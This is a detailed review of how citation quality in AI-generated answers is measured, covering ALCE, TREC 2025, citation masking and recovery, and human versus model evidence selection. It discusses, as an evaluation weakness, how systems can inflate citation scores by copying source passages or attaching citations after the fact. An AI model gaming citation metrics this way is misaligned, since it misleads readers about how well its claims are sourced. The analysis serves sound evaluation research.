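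The results fit this pattern. On one set of questions, GPT-4's answers with mid-sentence citations had 76.0% recall and 66.1% precision under ALCE. Under ALiiCE, recall fell to 69.3% and precision rose to 75.7%. The rankings also changed. GPT-3.5 had the highest ALCE precision when it received five passages, but under ALiiCE it did better with ten.

Parsing errors seem to matter little. In one case the parser left a stray "gas" in the claim "Other radiological signs of fetal death include gas Deuel's halo sign". When the researchers had GPT-3.5 tidy up the claims, the NLI model's verdict changed for 5 of 1,935 claims on one dataset and 32 of 3,923 on the other. A bigger limitation is that the method splits a sentence only where the answering model has placed citations. If all the citations are at the end, the sentence remains a single unit, however many facts it contains. Mid-sentence citations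 were uncommon at the time, appearing in only 8% of the answers from one GPT-3.5 set-up.

A unit can also be too short to judge. One part of ALCE has questions such as which films have Gong Li in the cast, and treats each title in the answer as a separate statement with its own citation. A judge that saw only the title "Mulan" and the cited passage could check only whether the passage mentioned something called *Mulan*, so a page about a different film of that name would pass. The judge needs the full claim, "Gong Li is in the cast of *Mulan*".

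Ordinary sentences can also depend on context. Liu and colleagues' annotators read each sentence alongside the question and the full response, but ALCE scores it as the model wrote it, without that context. An NLI model that receives "He was 25 years old" must infer who "he" is.

ChatGPT's citation recall on ALCE was 73.6% for factual questions with paragraph answers, 51.1% for "explain like I'm five" questions and 20.5% for lists. Both the difficulty of the questions and the size of the unit being scored changed, so these figures don't show how much each contributed to the differences.

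### Which sentences need a source

Recall also depends on which sentences go into the denominator. Liu and colleagues include every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another and because the system may be wrong. They leave out only sentences such as questions to the user and remarks about the system itself.

Later schemes are often more lenient. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, has an LLM judge decide whether each uncited sentence needed a citation. Concrete facts, numbers and comparisons need one, but introductions, transitions and summaries of claims that already have citations don't. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts a sentence as supported if the sources cited in it or in the adjacent sentences support all its claims.

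*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations supported by the US standards agency NIST. TREC scores any uncited sentence as unsupported. In the report's sample answer about the effects of sport on society, 9 of the 13 sentences have citations, so recall can't be higher than 9/13, or 0.69.

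The uncited opening sentence mostly lists the topics to come. DEEPRUBRIC's judge would probably accept it without a citation, which would raise the limit to 9/12, or 0.75. Another uncited sentence clearly needs a source. It says that Title IX, a US law against sex discrimination in education, increased women's participation in sport. But all four uncited sentences are next to a cited one, so the limit is 1.00 under Patel and colleagues' rule.

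The looser rule is defensible because writers often put one citation at the end of several related sentences. But under this rule, the reader no longer knows which source to open, and citations are largely meant to help readers find the right source quickly.

### Copying the source

The easiest way to write a sentence that a passage supports is to copy it from the passage. Liu and colleagues measured how closely sentences matched their sources with BLEU, a score for shared word sequences. Bing Chat had the highest similarity, 44.1 compared with 22.3 to 30.0 for three other search engines, and the highest citation precision. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately, but they didn't answer the question.

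Gao and colleagues report fluency and correctness separately from citation scores, because a system can get high citation scores by copying a passage and citing it. They tested two ways of doing this. The first used the top search result, a passage of about 100 words, as the whole answer. Its citation recall was 99.4%, compared with 73.6% for ChatGPT, but its fluency score was 20.8, compared with ChatGPT's 66.6. The second used only the first two sentences of that passage. Its citation recall was 98.7% and its fluency was normal, but its correctness score was 18.9, compared with ChatGPT's 40.4.

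The full set of scores was enough to detect both tricks, though the first only narrowly. The copied passage scored 35.1 on correctness, not far below ChatGPT. The fluency score revealed the trick, but it fell because the passage was much longer than a human answer, and Gao and colleagues describe that score as sensitive to length. An extract of intermediate length might score tolerably on both correctness and fluency. Measuring correctness also requires an answer key, and someone who sees only the citation scores would not detect either trick.

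### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues used their definitions to audit four search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They collected responses to 1,450 queries in February and March 2023, and 34 annotators judged them. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

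| System | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

YouChat lowered the average recall because it rarely gave its sentences adequate citations. The other three averaged 65%. Recall also varied by question type, averaging 58.5% on questions that had a long answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% on essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam.

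The audit's best-known finding is a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness across four systems. The four pairs of averages in the table reproduce this figure, so it doesn't show that individual responses have less trustworthy citations when they seem more helpful. The usefulness ratings also differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying may explain the pattern, but their evidence is a correlation of 0.80 across the same four systems.

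Annotators rated usefulness before they judged the citations, and they rated the system with the worst citations most useful. Evidently, people can't tell how well a response is sourced by reading it.

All four systems are now several generations out of date, so the audit is a baseline and says little about current products.

### TREC 2025

The 2025 TREC competition provides more recent figures from human judges. Systems answered two- or three-sentence requests in at most 400 words, citing segments from a fixed collection of web documents. To save effort, NIST assessors judged only the first citation in each sentence, giving it a weight of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

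- Weighted precision = total weight / number of citations judged.
- Weighted recall = total weight / number of sentences.

If the first sentence of a three-sentence answer has partial support, the second has full support and the third has no citation, weighted precision is 0.75 (1.5/2) and weighted recall is 0.50 (1.5/3).

Because only one citation per sentence was judged, an answer's weighted recall equals its weighted precision multiplied by the share of its sentences that have a citation. Many systems cited something in every sentence, so their two scores are identical. One system based on GPT-4.5 scored 0.51 for precision and 0.31 for recall, which implies that about 40% of its sentences had no citation. Unlike Liu and colleagues' precision, the TREC version does not measure superfluous citations, because a sentence's second and third citations were not judged.

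The best entry had a weighted precision and recall of 0.84, several scored below 0.1, and about half had a weighted recall below 0.42. The support scores come from only 17 requests, so small differences between entries don't mean much.

Assessors also measured the share of essential facts that each answer fully covered. Among the 20 entries scored entirely by hand, the one with the best support score came last on this measure, with 0.06. Upadhyay and colleagues don't describe how that entry worked, but its name, "no-llm-refined", suggests that its text was produced without a language model. The entry with the highest share, 0.39, had a weighted precision of only 0.36.

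Several entries did badly on both coverage and precision, so this wasn't a simple trade-off. But no entry that covered more than a quarter of the essential facts had a weighted precision above 0.48. Repeating a source closely and saying little is still the safest way to get a high support score, as it was in 2023.

### Research agents

Deep research systems search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. Patel and colleagues tested them by having them write the related-work sections of 63 recent papers from the papers' abstracts. An LLM judge counted a citation as precise if the source supported at least one claim in the sentence. Claim coverage, the counterpart of citation recall, used the rule about neighbouring sentences and also treated every sentence as if it cited the abstract.

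| System | Citation precision | Claim coverage | Essential facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.399 | 0.138 | 0.392 |
| Search agent with o3 | 0.425 | 0.495 | 0.348 |
| Search agent with Claude Opus 4 | 0.701 | 0.760 | 0.307 |
| DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | 0.944 | 0.895 | 0.307 |
| DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.904 | 0.937 | 0.331 |

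The models date from the first half of 2025. DeepScholar-ref, the researchers' own system, filters and ranks sources before it writes. With Claude Opus 4, it had much higher citation precision than a plain search agent using the same model, so the steps around a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI DeepResearch covered the most essential facts but had very low claim coverage, even under lenient rules.

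The test also shows that scores depend heavily on what the judge can read. When scoring the AI systems, the judge could use the excerpts the model had seen, but for related-work sections written by human researchers, it had only the title and abstract of each cited paper. This made the human citations look worse than they were. Patel and colleagues instead checked a small sample by hand and estimated a precision of 0.90 and a coverage of 0.85.

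Published precision figures use different rules for partial support. The table below applies five of these rules to the same three sentences. Sentence A is the bridge sentence, where two of the three citations support the same half. Sentence B cites one page that supports all of it, then a second that supports half. Sentence C cites one page that supports half of it.

| Precision rule | A | B | C |
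|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3/3 | 1/2 | 0/1 |
| ALCE with an NLI model | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0/1 |
| ALCE with human judges | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| TREC 2025 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| DeepScholar-Bench | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 |

Sentence C is probably the most common of these in practice, and its score can be anywhere from 0 to 1. DEEPRUBRIC's judge would also pass it, because the judge is instructed to accept a source that supports "some key points".

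One product can therefore have very different scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites DRBench, a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Patel and colleagues' figure for OpenAI's system was 40%. The tasks, the judges and possibly the product versions also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* also reports a best citation-quality score of 65% on a third benchmark, DRACO, which uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity. It notes that such benchmarks check whether a source backs a claim, but not whether the cited web address exists. A report can contain both unsupported claims and nonexistent addresses, which need different repairs.

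Low recall can also have several causes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reports that deep research systems still have poor citation recall, and traces the errors in three open systems to the component that made them. A component may produce a claim that no source supports, use text that an earlier component left uncited, drop the citations from its own output, or cite only some of the sources it needed. Each of these errors appears in the final report as a sentence without adequate support, but the claim itself is likely to be unfounded only in the first case.

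### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A system can cite sources as it writes, or write first and look for sources afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested both methods with ChatGPT. Citation recall was 73.6% when the model was given passages and cited them as it wrote. It fell to 26.7% when the model answered without seeing any documents and a search tool then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers written without documents were nearly as correct, but their wording often didn't resemble any passage closely enough for a match.

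Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared four methods that cite while writing with four that cite afterwards, using four datasets and, in nearly all cases, the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. On questions from ALCE, the most advanced method that cites afterwards scored 42% on "correctness", compared with 21% for the most advanced one that cites while writing. This score is an F1 measure of overlap with the citations that the dataset lists as correct, so it doesn't measure whether the cited passages support each sentence.

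Two library experts also checked whether the evidence supported every claim in a response. Averaged over all datasets and methods, the evidence supported every claim in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written alongside the text.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Gao and colleagues tested a crude method of adding citations to a finished answer, with one search and no check on the result. The advanced method in the later comparison retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies each citation. Saxena and colleagues found that access to retrieved sources made the biggest difference for both approaches, so the timing of citations may matter less than how thoroughly the system searches.

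On fact-checking claims, the paper reports that citing while writing had a correctness, measured as F1, of 94% but a coverage of 27%. It defines coverage as the share of the listed citations that appear in the response, which is nearly the same as its definition of recall. An F1 of 94% requires a recall of at least about 89%, so the two figures must come from different sets of responses or different ways of counting. The advice to cite while writing when precision matters most is based largely on this result.

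Citing afterwards also makes it easier to attach a post-rationalised citation, and none of these scores would detect it.

### Wrong answers and missing citations

When the cited passages don't support a sentence, either the citations are incomplete or the sentence is wrong. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) separates the two. In its example, a model is asked when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The answer "1960" is wrong whatever the model cites. If the model gives the right date but cites only the second document, its citations are incomplete, because a reader can't confirm from that document that Kinshasa is the capital.

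CiteControl is a benchmark built from questions with checkable answers and known evidence. It measures how much of that evidence a model cites, and was run on 18 models. This metric is overlap recall, so it doesn't need an LLM judge. Because the lists of evidence are meant to be complete, it also avoids most of the problems caused by missing labels.

When a single document contained the answer, nearly all models with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. On questions that required a chain of two to four documents, Qwen3-32B cited 62.5% of the evidence overall but 76.1% when its answer was right. Wrong answers therefore accounted for much of the apparent failure to cite. GPT-5.2 did best, with 80.2% overall and 87.0% on the questions it answered correctly. Models tended to cite too few documents, and some documents in a chain need to be cited even though they never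 mention the final answer.

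## Hiding a citation and asking people to put it back

Annotators who score support can see where the model put each citation, so they only have to decide whether to accept it. Xing and colleagues hide the citation and ask annotators where it belongs. They call this citation masking and recovery, and it works as follows:

1. Pick at random one evidence passage that the explanation cites.
2. Delete every marker for that passage, leaving the markers for other passages in place.
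3. Show annotators the claim, the verdict, the evidence passages and the whole explanation, with the chosen passage highlighted.
4. Ask them to select every sentence that should cite it. They can select several, or answer that no sentence should.
5. Compare their selection with the sentences that originally had the marker.

### Context in place of a paraphrase

Rashkin and colleagues' test relies on explicatures, which are paraphrases that make sense without context. Writing them takes a lot of work, and most automatic methods skip this step. Xing and colleagues instead show annotators the full explanation, so they can work out what each sentence means as they read.

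Their annotation guide includes an example about a video that supposedly showed Chinese people converting to Islam because of the coronavirus. According to the hidden passage, "both posts" of the video appeared before the first report of the outbreak in Wuhan. In the explanation, the model writes that "these dates" came before that report. An NLI model receives only this passage and this sentence, which don't identify the posts or the dates. An annotator can see from the two preceding sentences that the posts date from May and November 2019.

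In citation recovery, annotators see the explanation and the passage together, so they can use the passage to work out what a vague sentence was meant to say, which someone reading only the explanation can't do. Rashkin and colleagues avoided this problem by having annotators judge clarity before they saw the source.

The question also asks annotators to compare sentences, so they might pick the closest match even if the passage doesn't fully support it. Xing and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second example, about whether the typical anglerfish is seven feet long. The hidden passage traces a picture of a huge anglerfish to a 2012 museum exhibit. The explanation mentions the picture, but it refers to a 2021 article and calls the fish an authentic specimen. The expected answer is that no sentence should cite the passage. The example showed annotators that a sentence on the right subject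 isn't enough, but we can't tell from their answers how strictly they applied this.

### The scores

Let M be the set of sentences in which the model cited the hidden passage, and let A be the set of sentences an annotator selected.

- Precision = |A ∩ M| / |A|, the share of the annotator's choices where the model had put the citation.
- Recall = |A ∩ M| / |M|, the share of the model's citations that the annotator restored.
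- F1 = 2|A ∩ M| / (|A| + |M|).

Suppose the model cited the passage in sentence 2, and an annotator chooses sentences 2 and 5. One of the annotator's two choices matches, so precision is 1/2. The annotator restored the model's only citation, so recall is 1. F1 is 2/3.

The reference set here is the model's own citations, whereas the overlap scores for selected evidence use people's choices. Low precision therefore means that people would add citations, and low recall means that they wouldn't restore the ones the model made. If the model made one citation and an annotator chose that citation and one other, precision would be 0.50 and recall would be 1. Using the annotator's choices as the reference set would swap those two scores and leave F1 at 0.67. A developer who mistook which set was the reference could take the precision of 0.50 as a sign that the model cites too much and train it to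 cite less, when the annotator wanted one more citation.

The extra choice may also be the annotator's mistake. Xing and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the claim about Facebook donating a dollar per share. They hide the citation to passage 9, which states that Facebook makes no such donations. The annotator in the diagram picks the sentence about donations, which is right, and another that begins "Though it might initially appear benign". The scores are the same as in the case above. But passage 11 in the diagram begins "While it may seem harmless at first", so the second sentence looks like a paraphrase of passage 11, and the model was probably right not to cite passage 9 there. (The paper's table has different text for passage 11, the Better Business Bureau statement.)

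An F1 of zero is also ambiguous. If the annotator chooses only sentence 4 when the model cited sentence 2, the model may have put the marker in the wrong place. If the annotator answers that no sentence fits, the model may have misreported the passage, as in the anglerfish example. Precision is then 0/0, but the F1 formula still gives zero. To find out which error occurred, an evaluator has to look at the annotator's answers.

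### The study

Xing and colleagues sampled 100 claims from PolitiHop, a dataset of fact-checked claims with evidence that people selected. They had three 2023 models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, write the explanations. They also tried several others, including Falcon and MPT, but dropped them for writing repetitive text with fabricated citations.

The annotators were 68 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a pilot round. Three of the six questions in a pilot task were controls with known answers, and workers had to get every control right to continue. Two of the controls had exactly one correct sentence. For the third, the researchers had removed the correct sentence, so the right answer was that none fitted. The main study used new controls and excluded workers who scored below 70%.

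These checks keep out careless workers, but they may also exclude people who read citations differently from the researcher who approved the answers. The remaining annotators could therefore agree with each other more than ordinary readers would.

Five annotators answered for each claim. Xing and colleagues measured their agreement using Krippendorff's alpha with the Jaccard distance, and describe it as moderate to good for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Agreement was highest for GPT-4's explanations and lowest for Llama 2's, and no alpha in their chart is above about 0.6. With the MASI distance, which penalizes partial overlap more, alpha was 0.48 for GPT-4, 0.32 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for Llama 2. If one annotator picks sentences 3 and 4 and another picks only sentence 4, the distance between their answers is 0.67 under MASI and 0.50 under Jaccard.

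A convention usually traced to Krippendorff requires an alpha of at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. That standard is for labels that researchers intend to use individually, and averaging five answers removes some of the noise. But disagreement also limits how well any model can score. If four annotators choose sentence 2 and one chooses sentence 4, no placement of the citation can earn an average F1 above 0.80. A low score can therefore mean that the model cited badly or that the explanation had no obvious place for the citation.

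GPT-4 scored the highest F1, 0.74, when it had also selected the evidence. Its precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.79, so annotators restored about four in five of its citations. In the same condition, GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 and Llama 2 scored 0.49. Some of Llama 2's explanations contained the string "[1][2][3]", copied from the instructions. With 100 claims, the standard error of each mean is between 0.03 and 0.04, so GPT-4's lead is very unlikely to be chance, but the gap between the other two could easily be. All three models are long out of date, so these figures are mainly useful as a record of what the method found.

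The standard deviation of GPT-4's F1 was 0.31, which Xing and colleagues take to mean that it performs far worse in the worst cases. But a large spread is hard to avoid when people judge only one hidden passage per explanation. Suppose every explanation had five citations, and annotators always restored four of them and never the fifth. The explanations would all be equally good, yet the random choice of passage would give 80% of them a score of 1 and the rest 0, for a standard deviation of 0.40. The researchers avoided this in their automatic version, which tests every passage.

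Annotators can also score some points by guessing. In a five-sentence explanation with one hidden citation, picking a sentence at random gives an average F1 of 0.20. But the other markers are still visible, and Xing and colleagues had told the models to cite each passage only once and never to cite two in the same sentence. An annotator who noticed this pattern could rule out every sentence that already had a marker. If two sentences had markers, a random choice among the other three would average 0.33. Also ruling out an opening sentence that only repeats the verdict would raise the average to 0.50, about what Llama 2 scored.

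Probably few annotators used this shortcut, because in the guide's coronavirus example one of the correct sentences already cites another passage. Deleting all the citation markers would remove the shortcut.

After the recovery task, annotators rated how helpful each explanation was on a scale from 0 to 100. When the models worked from evidence that people had selected, GPT-3.5 had the highest average rating (72.5, compared with 66.9 for GPT-4) but a lower F1 than GPT-4 (0.52, compared with 0.63). Xing and colleagues conclude that an explanation can appear helpful and still mislead. Their conclusion is plausible, but these results support it only weakly, because GPT-4 came first on both measures when the models selected their own evidence.

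### Related tests

Schreieder and colleagues searched the literature in February 2025 and found that only two evaluation frameworks, ALCE and G-Eval, had been used in more than one study. G-Eval uses an LLM to rate text. No later study seems to have reused masking and recovery in its original form, but several projects hide citations in scientific writing and have software try to restore them.

*Overview of SCIDOCA 2025 Shared Task on Citation Prediction, Discovery, and Placement* (2025) describes a competition in which systems match candidate references from a list to the masked citations in a paragraph. *ATTRICITE* (2026) introduces a 4-billion-parameter model that has to search for the missing paper without such a list. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) test whether a citation matches the one a human author would include.

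In these tests, software is given a place in the text and has to find the source, whereas in the original protocol Xing and colleagues give people the source and ask them to find its place. The software restores citations made by human authors, so a low score counts against the software. In the original protocol, a low score counts against the model that wrote the explanation.

Both directions treat the original citation as the right answer, which is often too strict. On the CiteME benchmark, people recovered the author's citation only 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Choi and colleagues' system. Their system also looks for other valid citations. In the competition's sample paragraph, one sentence names the language models BERT and GPT-3, and the next begins "These models", followed by a masked citation. The sample answer is a 2018 paper by Radford and others, but nothing in the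 sentence identifies that paper rather than the other candidates.

*CiteEval* (2025) instead shows annotators the question, the retrieved passages and the response with its citations in place. They delete bad citations, add missing ones, and rate each statement's citations from 1 to 5. This records directly whether the model cited too much or too little, which is easy to misread in a recovery score. But annotators who can see a citation may keep it even if they would not have added it themselves, a problem that masking avoids.

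### Recovery and faithfulness

Xing and colleagues write that a high F1 indicates that an explanation attributes accurately and is "faithful to the source evidence". If "faithful" means supported by the source, they are partly right, since careful annotators won't restore a citation to a sentence that contradicts the passage. But the score covers only passages that the model cited. An invented sentence with no citation doesn't lower it unless an annotator attaches the hidden passage to that sentence. If the model took a fact from a passage and never cited it, there is no marker to hide. Both kinds of uncited sentence would lower citation recall in support scoring.

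If "faithful" means that the model relied on the cited passage, the conclusion doesn't follow. Annotators find the right sentence by comparing its content with the passage, and the two can match even if the model didn't use the passage to write the sentence. In the Berlin example, where the model had already learned the capital in training, annotators would put the citation back and F1 would be 1.

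A more extreme case is a system that writes its explanation first and then adds citations by matching content. Annotators would match content in much the same way, so they would restore most of those citations.

Some PolitiHop passages contain details that a model is unlikely to have memorized, such as the date of a particular Facebook post. If such a detail appears in the explanation, it probably came from the passage. But that conclusion depends on how obscure the detail is, and annotators would restore the citation just as readily for a well-known detail.

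A low score can be equally misleading about reliance. In the bridge example, the model turns "spring 1911" into "April 1911", so annotators who follow the anglerfish guidance should not restore the citation. Recall is then zero, although the model relied on the passage for the year.

Two models can match human evidence labels about equally well yet differ greatly in how much they rely on the evidence they cite. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a verdict on a claim and list the sentences that justify it. The first learned only from examples that included the evidence. The second also learned from examples with the evidence removed, where the correct output was "not enough information". On FEVER, their evidence F1 scores against human labels were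 80.0 and 78.1. When the researchers deleted the sentences that each model had cited, the first kept about 89% of its original accuracy and the second about 1%.

The first model kept giving verdicts, as expected, because it had never learned to abstain. But about 86% of those verdicts were correct, well above the 50% expected from guessing between "supported" and "refuted". The model could have used what it remembered from training, clues in the wording of the claim, or other evidence left in the document. Deng and colleagues scored selected sentences and didn't hide any citations. Still, people who try to restore a citation also judge it by its content, and they would have no obvious way to tell these two models apart.

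## Evidence chosen by people and evidence chosen by models

Either a person or a model can choose the evidence for a cited explanation. Xing and colleagues compared the two by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each write two explanations per claim, one from passages that people had selected and one from passages the model had selected itself. The models' selections differed a lot from the human ones. It is much less clear whether this made the explanations worse, because human and automatic annotators gave opposite answers about GPT-4.

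### How much the selections differ

| Who selected | Average number of passages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.16 | | | |
| GPT-4 | 5.07 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.68 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 6.24 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 chose three-quarters of the passages in the human set, but more than half of the passages it chose were not in that set. It also chose more passages than people did, although the prompt asked for the minimum number that kept the case complete and clear. The prompt's only worked example, about the seven-foot anglerfish, shows how much room that instruction leaves for different choices. The sample answer includes a sentence that traces the photo to a museum exhibit and another about how the museum's team built an oversized anglerfish. It omits a sentence stating outright that the fish in the photo is a plaster model,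 which many people would have picked.

The scores also understate how closely GPT-4 agreed with people, because Xing and colleagues compared its choices with only part of the evidence people had marked. Their claims come from PolitiHop, a dataset built from articles on the fact-checking site PolitiFact and described in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues, 2020). Annotators read each article, which averaged 28 sentences, and grouped the evidence into sets that were each enough to settle the claim. For example, one article gives two arguments that each defeat the claim that Chinese people were converting to Islam because of the coronavirus: the video is older than the outbreak, and Muslims can catch the disease.

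In PolitiHop's training data, one person annotated each article, marking an average of 2.4 evidence sets and about six evidence sentences. The test data combines the work of two annotators and averages 4.1 sets and nearly 12 sentences per article. When a claim had several sets, Xing and colleagues kept one at random. GPT-4 chose about five passages on average, close to the total that one person marks, but the study scored them against a single set of about three. Even if GPT-4 had always included the whole set, its precision would have been only about 0.62 (3.16/5.07).

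The random choice can penalise a selection that exactly matches a human one. In the paper's example, a claim has two human evidence sets, {8, 10} and {6, 7, 8}. A model that selects 6, 7 and 8 has an F1 of 1.00 against the matching set and 0.40 against the other, for an average of 0.70. A model that selects all four passages scores 0.86 and 0.67 against the same sets, so its average is higher, at 0.76, even though it matches neither set exactly. Scoring each selection against the closest human set would give the three-passage selection an F1 of 1.00.

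People also disagree with each other on this dataset. Ostrowski and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.437 for sentence selection. They also report a human evidence F1 of 0.52, with a precision of 0.49, apparently from scoring one annotator against the other. GPT-4's 0.47 isn't far below that, but the reference sets differ too much for a close comparison.

Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* They asked people and models to highlight the smallest stretch of text that supported a claim, using 186 Czech and Slovak claims with two human annotations each. The average F1 between the two human annotations was 0.48. Two small open models, Qwen3 14B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, reached 0.56 and 0.55 against one of the two sets of human annotations.

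Both models therefore agreed with one set of annotations more closely than the other people did, but the comparison favored the models in two ways. The models had to copy text word for word, and Jarolím and colleagues left out the cases where they failed to do so, which may have been the harder ones. The scoring also pairs each highlight with its best match on the other side and ignores unpaired highlights, so a model wouldn't lose points for highlighting too many passages. All the models agreed more closely with one set of annotations than with the other. The two sets came from different annotation tools, which may have led people to highlight differently.

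In *From Citations to Contributions* (Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh, 2026), experts read 50 research papers and picked the four references that each paper depended on most. The models also picked four per paper, so differences in set size don't affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices shared an average of 1.72 references with the experts' choices, and GPT-OSS-120B's shared 1.32. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore identical for each model, at 0.43 for Claude and 0.33 for GPT-OSS-120B. These scores are well above chance. For a paper with 40 references, two random sets of four would share 0.4 references on average. Claude and the expert had at least one reference in common in 90% of papers.

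Ebrahimi and colleagues then showed the experts four of a model's highly ranked suggestions. In about 78% of cases the experts said they would now include at least one, and in about 21% they said they had overlooked an important reference. The researchers warn that some of this may be anchoring, and it probably is, since people tend to accept a reasonable suggestion put in front of them. They kept the experts' original choices for scoring. But the experts' willingness to revise suggests that many papers have more than four defensible candidates, and that an overlap of 1.72 partly reflects which ones an expert happened to name first.

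### Which explanations cite more accurately

Xing and colleagues scored the explanations by hiding a citation and asking annotators to restore it. People did this for one passage per explanation. GPT-4 then did it for one passage per explanation, and again for every passage. The table gives the F1 of each model's explanations.

| Annotator | Evidence selected by | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
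| People, one passage | People | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| People, one passage | The model | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, one passage | People | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, one passage | The model | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, every passage | People | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, every passage | The model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Human annotators scored GPT-4's citation accuracy 0.11 higher when it had chosen the evidence itself than when people had chosen it, but GPT-4 as annotator scored it 0.07 lower. Xing and colleagues favor the automatic scores and conclude that human-curated evidence is essential for better explanations. They argue that people checked too little of each explanation to detect the difference, and that checking every passage gives a complete assessment.

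For GPT-4's explanations, the number of passages checked can't explain why people and models disagree. The automatic scores already favoured human-selected evidence when GPT-4 checked one passage per explanation, as people had, and checking the rest left the gap at 0.07. The other five annotator models also gave higher scores to explanations based on human-selected evidence, though for Llama 3.1 the difference was only 0.01.

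The gap is also unlikely to be noise. With 100 claims, if the two sets of explanations are treated as independent samples, the gap is about two and a half standard errors in the human scores and about two in GPT-4's scores. The other automatic annotators all judged the same explanations, so they add less confirmation than the same number of independent tests would.

The precision and recall behind the automatic scores show that GPT-4 mainly objected to missing citations. When it checked one passage per explanation, it restored nearly all the writer's citations, with a recall of 0.96 for human-selected passages and 0.97 for passages it had selected itself. But it also added citations the writer had not made, and it added more of them with its own passages, so its precision fell from 0.59 with human-selected passages to 0.50 with its own.

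Those additional citations aren't necessarily errors by the writer. The models were told to cite each passage only once, so an explanation that mentions the same fact in two sentences loses precision because the model followed instructions. Explanations based on model-selected evidence were also longer (171 tokens on average for GPT-4, compared with 141 for those based on human-selected evidence), which gives annotators more sentences to add citations to. Models may also mark sentences as needing a citation more readily than people do. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) reports that nearly all the models tested were more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had labelled "Citation needed", some by over 25%.

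The human scores also have problems, because annotators could rule out sentences that still had a citation marker, and a larger evidence set leaves fewer sentences to guess among. A random guess is right a third of the time if an explanation has five sentences and cites three passages in separate sentences, but half the time if it has six sentences and cites five. This effect could account for some of GPT-4's improvement with its own evidence, but it could account for all of the improvement only if most annotators were guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also selected larger sets, but their human scores barely changed.

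Annotators also agreed with each other less about explanations based on human-selected evidence, which lowers the highest average score those explanations could get. This may be because PolitiHop's annotators chose sentences that follow from one another, so a chosen passage may fit two neighbouring sentences of the explanation about equally well.

Checking every passage made a difference for the two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 as annotator restored 88% of GPT-3.5's citations with human-selected evidence and 76% with model-selected evidence. For Llama 2, the figures were 77% and 61%. These models probably cited less accurately from their own, larger selections. For GPT-4, the case for human-selected evidence depends on whether the extra citations were needed, and the human annotators' scores suggest they mostly weren't. People also found GPT-4's explanations more helpful when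 it had chosen the evidence itself, rating them 76.3 out of 100, compared with 66.9 for explanations based on human-selected evidence.

None of these scores measures whether the evidence was good. An explanation would score well if it accurately cited five irrelevant passages, and badly if it misplaced a citation to the decisive one.

### The share of fully attributed explanations

The study's widest gap is in the share of fully attributed explanations, those in which every passage reached an F1 of at least 0.6. GPT-4 as annotator judged 31% of the explanations it had written to be fully attributed when people selected the evidence, and 9% when models did.

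A larger set has to pass more checks, so this share would fall even if each citation were equally accurate. If passages pass independently, a 31% share for a set of 3.16 passages implies that each passage passes about 69% of the time. At that rate, every passage in a set of 5.07 would pass about 15% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for each automatic annotator. Its middle column is a rough estimate that does not appear in the paper.

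| Automatic annotator | Human-selected evidence | Expected from set size alone | Model-selected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31% | 15% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 51% | 35% |
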